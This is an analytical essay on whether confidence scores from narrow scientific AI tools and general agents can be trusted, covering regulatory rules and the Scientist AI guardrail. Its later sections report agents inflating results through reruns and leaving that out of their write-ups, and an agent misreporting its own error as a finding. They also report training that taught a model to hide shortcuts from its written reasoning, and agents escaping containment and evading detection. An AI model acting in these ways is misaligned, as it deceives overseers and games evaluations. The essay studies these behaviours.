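On average, models predict less accurately for molecules that differ more from their training data. *ToxLens* (2026) reports a test of a toxicity model on molecules sorted into four groups by their similarity to the closest training molecule. The mean AUC rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar. The model's stated probabilities were also less accurate for unfamiliar molecules, with an average calibration error of 0.13 in the least similar group and 0.08 in the most similar. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) reports that the error bars of materials models also became less accurate further from the training data. A model's uncertainty estimates can therefore deteriorate along with its predictions, which is a good reason to set a limit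 outside the model.

But results vary a lot around these averages. ToxLens's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.96 across the four groups for binding to an oestrogen receptor, but varied only modestly for the Ames test, which detects mutations in bacteria. Even an AUC of 0.77 is well above chance, so a regulator who rejected the whole least similar group would lose useful predictions. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) also stresses that accuracy follows a domain measure only on average, and that some compounds near the training data have larger errors than some far from it. A domain boundary is therefore another reliance rule, with its own coverage, missed errors and needless rejections.

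The difference in error inside and outside the domain can also look larger than it is. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* describes a model of how readily compounds pass from the blood into the brain. With 40 descriptors and 740 training compounds, the leverage threshold was 3 × 41/740, or 0.166. The typical error was 0.435 log units (a factor of about 2.7) for the 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 log units (a factor of about 9) for the 13 outside. The paper concludes that the boundary effectively marks the limits of the model's reliability.

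However, only nine of the 13 compounds exceeded the leverage threshold. The other four had ordinary structures and counted as outside the limits because the model's predictions for them were off by more than three standard deviations. It's circular to put compounds in a group because their errors are large and then report that the group has large errors. If the standard deviation was about 0.48, the typical error over all 212 test compounds, then those four account for at least 70% of the group's squared error. The other nine would have a typical error of at most 0.63, possibly no higher than that of the compounds inside the limits.

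A chemist also couldn't have used the second criterion on an untested compound, because calculating the error requires the true answer. In real use, those four would have passed as inside the domain, even though they were among the worst predictions in the test.

### Which similarity matters

Someone has to decide what makes two chemicals similar. The software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers 11 methods for setting an applicability domain. In *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory* (2026), researchers calculated the distance to the nearest training molecule separately in four representations and described fingerprint distance as only modestly useful for finding unreliable predictions.

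The right similarity measure depends on the property being predicted, just as the right measure for protein complexes depended on how a molecule sits in its pocket. The OECD warns that similarity indices alone may not be enough, because a fragment can be very important for one property and irrelevant to another. Sometimes a combination of fragments matters, as in cross-linking agents, which can tie two biological molecules together because they have two reactive groups. A chemist who knows the mechanism would immediately see that a molecule with only one of those groups can't do this, but a fingerprint that records which fragments are present, and not how many, could score the two as identical.

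### How regulators judge a single prediction

The OECD's 2004 principles covered models, and experience showed that a valid model can still produce unacceptable predictions. In 2023, the OECD added four principles for individual predictions. The input must be correct, the substance must be within the model's applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose.

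An assessor works through a checklist under these headings and rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high. Unmet or undocumented items count as high unless there is a good justification. The assessor then weighs the items by importance. An acceptable prediction should generally meet all the most important ones with low or medium uncertainty.

If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally stop the assessment there. Near the boundary, the decision depends on the reliability check, in which the assessor looks at how well the model predicts similar substances with good measurements, preferably ones that weren't in its training set. Accurate predictions for those substances can even support a prediction that is formally outside the domain, for instance if laboratories have tested more chemicals of that kind since the developer built the model.

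The assessor also compares the prediction with what chemists know. If a model classes a substance as harmless to the skin, but it is known to bind to proteins in a way that causes allergies, the prediction needs further explanation. Predictions of no effect need particular care when a model works by searching for known harmful fragments, because the substance may contain a harmful fragment that the model does not cover.

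Many QSAR programs now report automatically whether a substance is inside the model's applicability domain. The OECD accepts this but considers it important that someone can verify the result independently. AlphaFold's pLDDT would not meet this standard by itself, because rerunning the model only gives the same network's estimate again.

Agreement between predictions is stronger evidence if the models are independent. As a sensible precaution against shared errors, international guidance on mutagenic impurities in medicines, which the OECD cites, requires two types of model, one built on expert rules and one on statistics. A second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* adds a reporting format for results that rely on several predictions.

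Even a reliable prediction can be unusable. Suppose a decision depends on whether a substance's solubility in water is above or below a legal limit of 0.10 milligrams per litre, and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty. The OECD advises that this prediction isn't enough to decide. The same prediction would be adequate if the limit were 10 milligrams per litre.

### Drug regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to AI evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps. The company defines the question and the model's context of use (what the model does and what other evidence will contribute to the answer), then rates the model risk. It plans the tests needed to show that the model is credible for that use, runs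 them, documents the results, and decides whether the model is adequate.

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence is how serious a wrong decision would be. The FDA gives two hypothetical examples:

| | Choosing which trial participants can go home after a dose | Checking how full vials of an injectable drug are |
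|---|---|---|
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from every batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Result of a wrong decision | A life-threatening reaction away from hospital | Medication errors |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

These ratings cover the main terms in the earlier rule for when to accept an answer unchecked, which are how serious an unnoticed error would be and whether a check follows. The model's confidence about a particular participant or vial doesn't affect the ratings. The FDA considers confidence at the fourth step, when it asks how the company estimated the uncertainty of the model's predictions, how it kept the test data separate from the training data, and whether the test data resemble the data the model will be used on. If a person makes the final decision, the company should test the person and the model together,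 as in the pharmacist trial.

If the evidence falls short, the company can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, test the model more rigorously, improve it with more data, add safeguards, or change the modelling approach. Otherwise, it has to revise or drop the proposed use. In the first example, the company could keep the model and have a doctor review every participant the model would send home.

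The FDA also wants companies to monitor models in ongoing use, such as those in factories, and to define in advance what would trigger a new test. This works well for the vials, because samples from each batch regularly provide correct answers to check the model against. It would be much harder for a model whose predictions nobody checks.

The FDA document is a nonbinding draft, and there appears to be no final version yet. Henderson (2026), in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, noted that more than a year had passed since the comment period closed. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the departure of several senior officials has made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. But Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, describes plans for further guidance on AI software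 in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (EMA, 2026), a set of ten principles. They call for a clear context of use, testing in proportion to the risk, evaluation of the whole system including how people interact with it, and scheduled monitoring for changes in the data. Companies should also explain a model's performance and limitations in plain language. None of the principles mentions confidence scores. They aren't legally binding, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, though the EMA says they will underpin future guidance. At a meeting with industry in February 2026, the EMA (2026) cautioned that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context.

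### Permission separate from the score

In the argument for tool AI, users decide when to rely on the model by its confidence score. In regulated chemistry and medicine, a company first has to justify using the model for a particular decision, and the authority can refuse that use however confident the model is. This protects against some unknown unknowns, because a wrong prediction with a high score can still be rejected if the substance is outside the model's domain, if the model does badly on similar substances, or if the decision is too serious to rest on a model alone.

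This protection takes a lot of work, however. The OECD expects the reliability check to be the most complex part of the assessment, requiring in-depth analysis and expert judgement even with modern software. Nobody could do that for every structure in the AlphaFold database. When regulators screen whole databases of chemicals, the OECD allows them to assess only the model and skip the individual predictions, so users are again relying on the model's average performance. The studies of leverage and similarity test only where to draw boundaries, so they don't show whether assessors who follow the checklists make better decisions.

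Most uses of AlphaFold and the co-folding models also fall outside these rules. The FDA draft excludes drug discovery, so a chemist who picks a molecule because of its ipTM score doesn't need to show that the score is credible. This exclusion is reasonable when laboratory and clinical tests follow, since a molecule that doesn't bind will usually fail them. But those tests can't recover a good molecule that the chemist discarded because of its low score.

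## Narrow tools and general agents compared

The evidence so far covers only narrow tools, whose uncertainty scores flag many errors but miss others. The argument for tool AI also depends on general agents doing worse.

The ideal test would give a specialist and a general model the same scientific questions, ask both for a confidence score with each answer, and compare the scores' calibration and AUC. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest recent result covers only a general model. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 bound their targets in the laboratory, a success rate of 11%. To judge that rate, we would need a specialist model's designs for the same targets, since some targets are much easier to bind than others. The rate also doesn't show whether GPT-6.2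 could have predicted which 35 would bind, as a useful confidence score would.

### What a general model's confidence refers to

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, but multiplying the probabilities of the words in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the answer is true. If a model is certain of an answer and could phrase it in four equally likely ways, each phrasing has a probability of only 25%. To gauge confidence, users can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which is a self-report like pLDDT, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree, much as the CORE Score does for co-folding models.

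It is also less clear what a general agent's score should predict. AlphaFold's score network learned from predictions that could be graded against measured structures. A general agent may deliver a research report with 50 claims and a dozen choices of method, and there is no comparable measurement to grade it against. Even if each claim has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only 36%. The user needs to know which claims are doubtful, which a single score for the whole report can't show.

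### Why general models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to produce text like its training data. If it can't distinguish true statements of some kind from false ones, it will produce some of the false ones. For example, if the training data never mention a person's birthday, any date looks about as plausible to the model as the true one. This resembles the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs that overlap with familiar ones.

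The second stage is grading. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits ignorance. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × k

and beats the zero for "I don't know" only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing pays above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9 points, above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the scoring of the tests that already dominate leaderboards. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't be enough while the main ones still reward guessing.

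Human preferences can have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to sound sure. The paper also reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Models have changed a great deal since then, and comparable measurements of late-2026 models appear to be scarce.

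Premise 3, that errors concentrate on unfamiliar inputs, seems to hold for general models too. According to research reviewed in *PhantomBench* (2026), a model is more likely to make up information about a concept the rarer it is in the training data. The benchmark asks about concepts that don't exist, because any fact a model supplies about them must be invented. It finds that models treat these concepts much like rare real ones. AlphaFold 3 fails similarly by giving high scores to short AntiFam sequences, which aren't real proteins.

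Narrow tools and general models can both be overconfident, but a narrow tool's overconfidence is easier to correct. A few dozen checked answers can be enough, because all the tool's answers are of the same kind. A general model answers questions about law, chemistry and its own code, and a correction fitted to one of these may not suit another.

### Agents as judges of their own research

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested agents on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.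 Because the agent didn't recognize its mistake, asking how confident it was would probably not have produced a warning.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. In earlier experiments, language models rated their own writing above that of other models, which might partly reflect real differences in quality. Quality can't explain the preference here, because the human work was better. An agent's assessment of its own report is therefore a doubtful source of warnings.

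In another Epoch test, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique for language models and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gains, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none. When progress stalled, both models reran nearly identical training runs so that some would look better by chance.

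This is the same selection effect that inflates top confidence scores. A reader can allow for it only if the write-up mentions the discarded runs. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and only for some of the results, while Sol's left them out. Both models had written in their working that the reruns would falsely inflate their results. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means earning a high grade in a way the task-setter didn't intend. They leave open how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

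Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them, and omitted that the mechanisms had little effect. Later, GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the published technique, got the highest score with a method derived from it and never mentioned the source. Most statements in the reports weren't false, so someone who checked each sentence for accuracy could have approved them, and Epoch's researchers had to check the underlying work.

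A structure predictor can make a large error, but it can't run an experiment ten times and report only the best result without its user's knowledge. A user who generates 25 structures and keeps the one with the highest ipTM knows about the other 24.

### Training that removes the admission

Owen and Bye could detect the reruns partly because the models had written about them. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent's written reasoning can be a second source of warnings, besides any confidence the agent states. A training accident at Google showed how easily developers can damage that source.

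*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

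If the 26% reflects the true number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have shown a 10% improvement, while searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a much larger one.

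In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, made the model stop mentioning them in the penalised run. The run was small and was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

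Self-reports can become misleading even when nobody penalises admissions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models that learned to cheat during training. Some runs included a KL penalty, a common device that discourages a model from drifting far from how it wrote before training. With the penalty, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. A plausible explanation is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so a long passage about it would incur a large penalty, while the few lines of code that do the cheating would add little to the penalty.

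### Why a structure predictor has no such motive

The score module in *SimpleFold* learns separately from the frozen folding model. For each structure, the module's training penalty is

−ln(probability it gave to the correct class of grades)

Suppose a group of structures look the same to the module, but 30% of them deserve a grade of about 91 and the other 70% about 51. If the module assigns probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, pLDDT is 63 and the average penalty is 0.61. If it exaggerates, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, pLDDT rises to 87 but the average penalty rises to 1.64. The average penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the true shares. Nothing in this training rewards a high score, and because the folding model is frozen, its structures can't change to improve the module's results.

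The score can still be wrong, for example when the module fails to distinguish an altered protein from the original. But that error comes from missing information, and nothing in training encourages scores that misrepresent the information in the module's activations.

This is a real advantage for narrow tools, though it comes from how developers train them and not from their narrowness. OpenDDE's training rewarded predicted surfaces that fit together well, and its score gave the weakest warning about mutated antibodies. A company that trained a structure predictor on customers' satisfaction could create a stronger incentive to look right. Conversely, developers could train a general model to state honest percentages. If it states confidence c and earns 1 − (1 − c)² when right and 1 − c² when wrong, its expected reward is

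p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − c²)

which is highest when c equals p, its true chance of being right. This only works on questions whose answers the developers can check. It also wouldn't make the model disclose failed reruns, because it grades the stated percentage and not what the report leaves out.

Error rates and misconduct need separate comparisons. A general model might one day be better calibrated than AlphaFold on protein structures and still conceal a shortcut it took, while a narrow tool might be wrong more often than an agent but never act on its own mistakes. Combining error rates and misconduct into one safety score would hide the difference that matters to a particular user.

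### Checks that a narrow tool cannot run

AlphaFold 3 returns a structure for any sequence it receives. It has no way to warn users that the sequence appears in AntiFam, or that choosing a drug candidate requires an estimate of binding strength instead of ipTM. A general agent could give both warnings, and could also write the short program needed to catch cyclic peptides drawn with an open ring.

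Agents can also run more demanding checks. *Automating MD simulations for Proteins using Large language Models* (2025) connects a language model to 45 tools for molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move under physical forces. The agent can prepare a protein, run the simulation, analyse the result and use it to choose the next step. In principle, such an agent could simulate a confident prediction of ATP in a packed pocket to test whether the molecule stays there, much as Masters and colleagues did. This would be a valuable check because a simulation based on physical forces doesn't share the gaps in AlphaFold's training data.

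However, nobody seems to have measured how often agents choose to run such checks on a structure predictor, or how many errors they catch. In the Epoch results, Hong, Burnham and Bye found that agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work that takes judgement. This suggests that agents will find it harder to notice that a result needs a simulation than to run one that has been specified. GPT-6 Astra had the means to find out why 22% of its runs were empty but didn't use them. Until such measurements exist, it seems safer for a person to decide which checks are compulsory and for the agent to carry them out.

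### When an agent reads the score

Scientists increasingly combine the two kinds of system by having a general agent call a narrow tool and report the result. The user may then see only the agent's account of the tool's confidence score.

*Autonomous Multi-Agent AI for High-Throughput Polymer Informatics* (2026) includes an example of a language model reporting a narrow tool's uncertainty. A simulated AlphaFold supplied a structure, its pLDDT and a map of its PAE. One agent turned these into pictures, another described the pictures in words, and a language model wrote the final report. The report called the average pLDDT of 89.45 "very high" and expressed strong confidence in most of the sequence. On AlphaFold's usual scale, "very high" begins at 90, so the report placed the score one category too high. The report also expressed high confidence in a structure with several domains, but the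 language model had received the PAE, which indicates how reliable the angles between those domains are, only as a description of a picture.

A score can also change meaning between the tool's output and the agent's answer. *Federation Is Nearly Free, Reasoning Is Not* (2026) tests agents that predict what a protein does. One version of the instructions tells the agent to search for similar known sequences first, at a nominal cost of $5, and to stop there unless confidence is low. If the best match shares less than 70% of its sequence, or there is no match, the agent calls AlphaFold for $10 and uses the average pLDDT (AlphaFold's confidence in its predicted structure), divided by 100. The agent must then report its own confidence in the answer, from 0 to 1, based on what the tools returned.

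The two numbers are now on the same scale, so one could easily be presented as the other, even though pLDDT estimates whether the structure is right, not whether the agent has identified the protein's function. Averaging also hides low scores in individual regions. If 240 residues score 95 and the 60 around the active site score 40, the average is a reassuring 84, even though the structure is doubtful at the active site, where the protein does its work. The agent calls AlphaFold only when it finds no close match, so it uses the score mostly on less familiar proteins, where a high score most needs checking.

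AlphaFold 2's confidence score, pLDDT, remains informative when another model uses the predicted structure. *Scaling-Aware Adapter for Structure-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions about proteins from their structures. Its answers were almost as close to the reference texts when the structures came from AlphaFold 2 as when they came from experiments. Among the predicted structures, though, the average closeness was 0.513 for those with a pLDDT of at least 90 and 0.393 for those below 70. The measure counts shared wording, not accuracy, and proteins with low scores may be harder to describe anyway. Still, a reader who saw a low pLDDT alongside the text would have some warning that the text was less reliable.

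Whether an agent helps overall depends on the warnings it loses and the errors it catches. Suppose a tool flags a share s of its wrong answers, the agent passes on a share a of those flags, and the agent's own checks catch a share c of all the errors that would otherwise reach the user without a flag. The user is then warned about

s × a + (1 − s × a) × c

of the errors, compared with s when reading the tool directly. If the tool flags 75% and the agent passes on 80% of the flags, 60% of the errors still carry a warning. The agent's checks must catch more than 37.5% of the rest just to make up for the flags it dropped, and more than that if the agent adds errors of its own. No published study appears to report all three numbers for a scientific agent.

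An agent can also make a confidence score less reliable by optimising for it. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) uses an agent to rearrange the related sequences that AlphaFold 3 receives, run the model, look at the result and try again. If the agent kept whatever raised ipTM, it would in effect be searching for inputs whose scores are too high. The developers therefore told it to seek converging biological, statistical and physical evidence "rather than mechanically maximizing a single confidence value", and hid the measured structures from it. These precautions are sensible, but an agent may not follow its instructions, and the agents in Owen and Bye's test inflated their results even though they recognised what they were doing.

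Developers can protect the warning more simply by having ordinary software attach the tool's original output to the agent's report, including the score for every residue, the PAE and the number of runs. The agent can then interpret the scores but can't round them up or leave them out.

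## What the evidence means for the case for tool AI

The argument from confidence scores is one of several arguments for tool AI. The others rely on different safeguards, so the evidence about scores matters a lot to some and very little to others.

### Five positions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential early proposal for tool AI in 2012. In his account, an agent works out which action would best serve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps, for example, plans a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it. The safeguard is the judgement of the person, who must be able to recognise a bad recommendation.

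In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that highly capable AI could consist of many separate services, each with a limited task, time and budget. Some would act, and others would develop new services. People could then get the benefits of very advanced AI without building a single all-purpose agent, and could use independent services to check one another.

Goforth's *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything* quotes a New York Times article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus argues that in studies, generative AI has deceived its operators and attempted blackmail, and that AlphaFold and Waymo's driving systems won't do this because they operate within much narrower limits. A Waymo car acts constantly, so his argument applies to narrow agents as well as narrow tools.

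The physicist Max Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control. A company would have to provide a quantitative guarantee of control before releasing a system, much as makers of aircraft and drugs must show that their products are safe. Critics object that this definition would count a controllable agent as a tool, whereas most people use the word for AI that doesn't act on its own. The definition also sets a standard but gives no method for meeting it.

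In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of pursuing goals. They argue that a dangerous agent needs the means to act, goals, and intelligence. Karnofsky's tool lacks the means to act, and Marcus's specialised systems have limited intelligence. Scientist AI would have broad intelligence but no goals, and would output only probabilities. It would therefore be a tool AI, but not a narrow one. It is also the only one of the five proposals to make explicit uncertainty part of the safety design.

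### How Scientist AI would block an action

Scientist AI could answer researchers' questions directly or serve as a guardrail that checks the actions another AI proposes. The guardrail would work in four steps:

1. A world model generates many theories that could explain the available data. Each theory gets a weight, which is higher if the theory fits the data well and lower if it takes longer to write down. Each extra bit of length halves the starting weight, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.
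2. Each theory implies some probability that the proposed action would cause harm. A safety rule can also have several plausible meanings, and the system considers all of them instead of choosing one.
3. A second component, the inference machine, averages these probabilities according to the theories' weights. An exact calculation would involve far too many theories, so a neural network approximates it.
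4. If the probability of harm is above a limit that people have chosen, software blocks the action.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's drug pumps, and three theories about it are still plausible:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch works as intended | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
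| It sometimes freezes older pumps | 0.08 | 30% | 0.024 |
| It disables the pumps' alarms | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 |

A system that kept only its best theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. The weighted average, the sum of the last column, is 4.3%, and nearly all of it comes from the two less likely theories. Ordinary training does not reward a model for keeping such theories, because a model that relies entirely on one good explanation scores as well as one that considers several.

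With a limit of 5%, the average would still let the patch through. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out a more cautious rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If all the theories are equally plausible, the committee can avoid underestimating the risk by adopting its most pessimistic member's figure. If some theories are more plausible than others, the rule picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability. In the table, this is the second theory, so the estimate is 30% and the guardrail blocks the patch.

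The estimate is at least as high as the true risk whenever the true theory has the largest weight. The chosen theory then has no more weight than the true one, but its product of weight and harm probability is at least as large, so its harm probability can't be lower. If the first theory is true, the rule is overcautious. If the third is true, the real risk is 90% and the estimate of 30% is far too low. Bengio and colleagues proved, in the simpler of their two settings, that the true theory eventually gains the largest weight as independent observations accumulate, provided it was among the candidates from the start. The proof doesn't establish how many observations this takes.

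The guardrail can therefore have unknown unknowns too. If none of its theories includes a danger, the estimated risk will be low and nothing will trigger a block. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues compare finding good theories to finding all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. They suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory, so that it at least includes the explanations people have already found. If the true theory is still missing, the weights can concentrate on a wrong one, as happens with misspecified interatomic potentials. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a stricter limit when the neural network's approximation is uncertain. In the example, if the average of 4.3% could be off by two percentage points, the guardrail should block the patch.

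This design doesn't need premise 5 of the original argument, that users heed the score, because software acts on the estimate. But it relies even more on premise 4, that the system can detect when a case is unfamiliar. Researchers could test AlphaFold's scores against thousands of measured structures, but they have no comparable record of outcomes for actions that nobody has taken before.

### The safety case of 2026

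In July 2026, LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio launched to build Scientist AI, released a formal safety case. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers should train the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities.

Most text would enter the training data as "someone claimed X" instead of as X, so the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether X is true. Calibration alone can't solve this problem. Suppose 80% of old medical books attribute stomach ulcers to stress. A model that gives this claim an 80% chance of appearing in such a book is perfectly calibrated about the books, but it has learned nothing about whether stress causes ulcers.

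Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. It could learn to predict the effects of its answers, but developers couldn't choose between versions of it based on the outcomes their answers had led to. This is meant to remove any incentive for the Predictor to manipulate people.

The guardrail now also applies to the Predictor's own answers. It compares the probability p of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer, using log-odds:

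log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set amount. An increase in risk from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, and an increase from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000 raises them by 0.69. The rule therefore treats any doubling of a small risk almost the same, down to a floor that the designers set.

Many small increases can still add up. If 50 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects were additive, the odds would rise about 148-fold, even though each answer was below a limit of, say, 0.5. The 2026 paper also limits the system's total effect, but leaves it to designers to show that the limit on single answers keeps the total below that limit.

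The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would push the total risk above the limit despite the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible untrained Predictors are grouped by similar scores on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. Nobody can calculate either number directly. Experiments could show that an assumed value of R is too low, but couldn't by themselves prove that it is high enough.

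Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with the guardrail wrongly approving 100 critical messages to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They stress that this is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But real mistakes are probably far from independent, since one false belief about which messages are harmful could cause all 10,000. R could therefore be much larger than the illustration suggests.

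The theorem covers only the Predictor's own potential to cause harm in this way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. A separate argument is that the Predictor becomes accurate with enough data and computing power, but a real system with limited resources could still be overconfident about some questions. The most developed proposal for safety through uncertainty therefore gives no guarantee against the kind of error that confidence scores are supposed to reveal.

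So far the case is theoretical. The 2026 paper leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

### Four hazards

The exclusions in LawZero's statement show that "safe" can mean many things. At least four hazards matter for the case for tool AI. We can see which of them a confidence score addresses by supposing that the score is perfect, giving every wrong answer 0 and every right answer 100.

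| Hazard | Example | Effect of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A model places a molecule in a pocket that can't hold it | The user knows the answer is wrong |
| Unwanted goals | An agent breaks out of its test environment to cheat | None, since the score rates the answer and not how the agent got it |
| Deliberate misuse | Somebody uses a biological model to design a weapon | The misuser learns which designs would work |
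| Consequences nobody asked about | A generator works as promised but is easy to turn into a bomb | The user learns that the generator works |

Even a perfect uncertainty score helps only with honest mistakes, not with unwanted goals, which are now a practical concern for general agents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. Such an agent may be entirely right about the task and have good reason to be confident, so low reported uncertainty would not rule out this behaviour.

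Narrowness gives little protection against misuse. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the danger of losing control of AI depends on general intelligence, but that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon with a model that is powerful only in biology. The article doesn't estimate how much such a model would help, and the expert would still have to make the weapon in a laboratory. The argument is still sound, because the abilities that make a biological model useful for medicine are also the ones that someone would want for misuse.

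A reliable confidence score could make misuse easier. Filtering designs by AlphaFold's confidence saves protein designers many failed experiments, and it could do the same for someone designing a harmful protein. Narrow tools are also less able to screen out misuse. AlphaFold 3 has no way to assess what a user wants a structure for, while a general model can recognise and refuse some harmful requests.

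Scientist AI would estimate the risk of answering a question and withhold the answer if the risk was too high. But Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and they also called for safeguards outside the model, namely laws and international treaties. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio worries that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". Tegmark has suggested that reasonable standards, another external safeguard, would presumably ban completely unrestricted assistants and allow more limited ones.

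### The fusion generator

The fourth hazard is the hardest to foresee because it involves no factual error or intent to harm. The AI researcher John Wentworth illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a user asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that could power a house. The design works, and the user publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model's answer would have been yes, and anyone can now use the plans to build one.

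A confidence score would not have helped here, because a score of 99% for "this generator will work" would have been correct and would have encouraged the user to build it.

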